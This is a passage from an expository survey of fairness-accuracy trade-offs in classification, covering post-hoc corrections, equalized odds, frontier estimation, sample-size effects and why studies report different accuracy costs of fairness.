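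All these rules use the applicant's group. *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2023) derives the most accurate rule for a lender who doesn't know the group. The lender starts with the most accurate unconstrained classifier and chooses which decisions to reverse. Reversing a decision lowers expected accuracy in proportion to the classifier's confidence, by 0.4 for a person with a 70% chance of repaying but only 0.02 for one with a 51% chance. The expected reduction in the difference between the groups depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group and to have each outcome. The person's "bias score" is this reduction divided by the loss of accuracy.

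For equal opportunity, the lender chooses one limit and reverses every decision whose bias score is above it. For equalized odds, each person has two bias scores, one for each rate, and the lender reverses a decision if a weighted sum of the two is high enough. Chen and colleagues tested the method on census income data, COMPAS and photographs of celebrities. It did better than methods applied during training and was competitive with corrections that use each person's group.

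### When random draws aren't allowed

Tang and Zhang proved that a deterministic classifier satisfies equalized odds only under two conditions:

- Each decision goes to some members of every group.
- Among people with the same outcome, the cells that receive a given decision contain the same share of every group.

The second condition is really equalized odds itself, written as a sum over cells, but writing it this way makes the difficulty visible. A lender who knows the original label and the group can split A's qualified people only into shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and D's into 0.6 and 0.4. By accepting whole cells, it can give A a TPR of 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and D a TPR of 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1. The only values in common are 0 and 1. (These belong to the classifiers that reject or accept everyone. They do satisfy equalized odds, although the first condition excludes them.)

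More cells give more possible sums, so a near match becomes easier to find. A developer can also imitate a random draw by using an irrelevant detail in the file, such as the last digits of an account number. The classifier is then technically deterministic, but its decision is as arbitrary for the applicant as a random draw.

The same problem arises when the outcome is numerical. Tang and Zhang analyze a simple case in which the group influences a feature, both influence the outcome, and these relationships are linear with added noise. Unless all the noise is Gaussian, no linear prediction that uses the feature can satisfy equalized odds. Randomized predictions can, but Tang and Zhang warn that people may misuse the randomness in ways that make the decisions deterministic again.

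### One model against a thousand

Cruz and Hardt's study is still the largest test of these ideas on census data. In each of 11 comparisons, one corrected model matched or beat the others. The study used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, including income (1.6 million people), employment and health insurance, plus a sixth dataset on medical care. In the main comparisons, the protected attribute was race, with four groups, and the gap was the largest difference in TPR or FPR between any two groups.

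Each comparison had four steps:

1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the data, with 50 random settings for each combination of learning algorithm and fairness method.
2. On another 20%, find the best cut-offs for every model with no limit on the gap, and pick the most accurate model.
3. Correct that one model for each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01. A linear program finds the best TPR and FPR for each group, subject to the limit on their differences.
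4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on the last 20%.

"Matched" includes differences within a 95% confidence interval, so some other method could be slightly better. But a developer who wants a different point on the frontier only has to re-solve a small linear program, whereas methods that act during training usually require training a new model for each point.

Among the other methods, those that change the training data did worst. The prototype representations of Zemel and colleagues reached small gaps but lost a lot of accuracy. Methods that act during training did best, though one of them took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model of the same type. A few fairness methods had higher test accuracy than ordinary models, which Cruz and Hardt suggest may be due to the extra computation.

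Tang and Zhang compared several methods on real datasets and found that Hardt and colleagues' correction had the smallest violation of equalized odds but not the lowest error. We can't tell from this which method is best without seeing each method's full trade-off between error and violation.

### Estimating the frontier without training a fair model

Sharma and colleagues estimate the frontier using only a list of probabilities and groups, without features, actual outcomes or a new model. For a given penalty, they use part of the list to calculate the two cut-offs and the rest to estimate the errors and TPRs. Each accepted person with probability c adds 1 − c to the expected number of errors, and each rejected person adds c. A similar sum gives the TPRs. They then adjust the penalty until the TPR difference is at the desired level.

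The estimated frontier for equal opportunity had fewer errors than each of three existing methods on simulated data, on images that many people had labeled, and on Adult, an older census income dataset. This suggests that the methods could still improve.

How much room there is depends on whether the probabilities are right. For Adult they came from a logistic regression, whose errors carry over to the frontier. An overconfident model makes the frontier look better than it is. Suppose the model gives each of ten people a 90% chance of a high income when the true chance is 70%. If a classifier labels them all 1, the estimated number of errors is one, but the true expected number is three.

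The method also covers only demographic parity and equal opportunity. Equalized odds adds a constraint to equal opportunity, so at any permitted gap it can be no more accurate than the equal opportunity frontier. For the 200 applicants, the two have the same minimum number of errors at gaps of 0.12 and above, but at a gap of zero equalized odds requires 7.5 more errors.

Wilms and Heitz likewise show that for a single rate, the frontier depends only on how the probabilities are distributed within each group. An auditor who knows these distributions can tell how far a company's classifier is from the frontier without knowing how the company built it. This could matter in discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether the company could have met its goals with less inequality.

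### What a limited sample does

The theory assumes the population is known, but a developer has only a sample. Cut-offs chosen to work well on that sample will usually do somewhat worse on new people. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* points out that if the sample is very small, the estimates can be so noisy that no classifier appears to satisfy all the limits at once.

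Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found that estimating a model from a limited sample can raise one group's error and lower the other's, even when the overall loss is small. A developer who aimed for a particular compromise between the groups may therefore end up with a different one. They study linear regression with one model for everyone and define fairness as the difference between the groups' average squared errors, so their numbers don't carry over to equalized odds.

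The error in the estimated frontier shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Fallah and colleagues also find that if the features predict the outcome similarly in both groups, the developer should collect more data on the group that counts more in the objective and whose features vary more. If the features predict the outcome very differently in the two groups, collecting roughly equal amounts of data on each is better.

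### Better features move the whole curve

A frontier describes what is possible with a particular feature set. If the population is known, adding features cannot make the frontier worse, because the lender can always ignore them.

In the credit section, better data on D gave it the same rates as A, so the lender could keep every decision, with 40 errors and no gap. No classifier makes fewer errors at any permitted gap, so the frontier is flat. The minimum was also 40 with the original data, but reducing the gap to zero then added 27 errors. It now adds none, which shows that the extra errors were due to the lender's data rather than the task itself.

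The measured loss in accuracy from requiring a zero gap can also rise when the features improve. For the twelve applicants, requiring a zero gap added no errors when the lender knew only their schools. It added two errors once the lender also knew who had a driver's license, although the frontier didn't get worse anywhere.

In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) try to improve the trade-off by transforming the features instead of collecting new ones. They calculate how much accuracy a corrected classifier gains as the permitted gap grows, and show that the trade-off is better when people's features are concentrated near the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. They then train a network to move the features there. On real data, correcting this network's output worked consistently better than correcting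 an ordinary network's output.

Their experiments use demographic parity, so they don't contradict Cruz and Hardt. A transformation also can't add information, so if it improves the results, the ordinary model must have fallen short of what the original features allowed. The true frontier for those features is unchanged.

### Why the reported costs differ so much

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* presents a method that corrects a trained model using each person's group. On census income data, the method reduced the TPR difference from 0.14 to 0.03 and the FPR difference from 0.08 to 0.03, while accuracy fell only from 79% to 78%. When the method also had to make precision similar across groups, accuracy fell to 75%, as one would expect from the conflict between equalizing precision and equalizing error rates in the COMPAS debate.

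At the other extreme, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested on several census tasks a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group. On average, the method reduced the gap by 8.7 percentage points and accuracy by 13.3. Reweighting the training data lowered accuracy by about 0.01 points, but it reduced the gap by only 0.4 points. Kenfack and colleagues' results fall in between. Their pretrained model for tabular data improved fairness measures by 32–75% on 120 census tasks, while lowering accuracy by 2–11%.

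The 200 applicants show how such results can all be correct. This table gives the fewest errors at each permitted gap under different conditions:

| | 0 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum gap, group known | 67 | 55 | 52 | 40 |
| Half-sum gap, group known | 67 | 55 | 48 | 40 |
| Maximum gap, group hidden | 70 | 59.2 | 52 | 52 |
| Maximum gap, better data on D | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

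With a limit of 0.2, a classifier can make four fewer errors under the half-sum gap than under the maximum gap, because a small FPR difference can make up for a large TPR difference. The number of groups matters even more. For the most accurate income model in Cruz and Hardt's study, the gap was 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with the two largest. The 13-point loss is for *intersectional* groups, which combine several attributes and so are smaller and more numerous. As in the credit study, the worst-predicted group limits all the others. Accuracy in the worst-served group also fell by 13 points, so the method seems to have made predictions worse for other groups without helping the people who were worst off.

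The same method reduced another measure of accuracy, balanced accuracy, by only 5.7 points. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to people with outcome 1 and people with outcome 0.

The measured loss of accuracy depends on the baseline. Reducing the gap to zero adds 15 errors compared with the original classifier, or 27 compared with the most accurate one, so the same corrected classifier loses either 7.5 or 13.5 percentage points of accuracy. The baseline is also a problem in Kenfack and colleagues' results, because they compare a model built on a deliberately lightweight network with the strongest ordinary models. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the network and not from the fairness training. Cruz and Hardt's method of comparing models by their best unconstrained accuracy would help to separate the two.

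A lender who can't use the group can reach a gap of zero only by ignoring the label, which means making 70 errors. With richer data the disadvantage may be smaller, because other features partly reveal the group. Wilms and Heitz examined a method that trained on Adult without the protected attribute and aimed for similar acceptance rates. When they reconstructed its decisions, they found that it had in effect learned a different cut-off for each group. Kenfack and colleagues' model also doesn't use the group to make predictions, while the correction that lowers accuracy only from 79% to 78% does.

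If the recorded outcomes used as labels are biased, some of the measured loss in accuracy isn't real. In Dutta and colleagues' hiring example, past employers favored group A, so a classifier that identifies the qualified people perfectly would disagree with the past decisions about 14% of the time. If those decisions were used as labels, fairness would appear to lower accuracy by about 14 percentage points, although accuracy measured against actual qualifications would have risen by the same amount.
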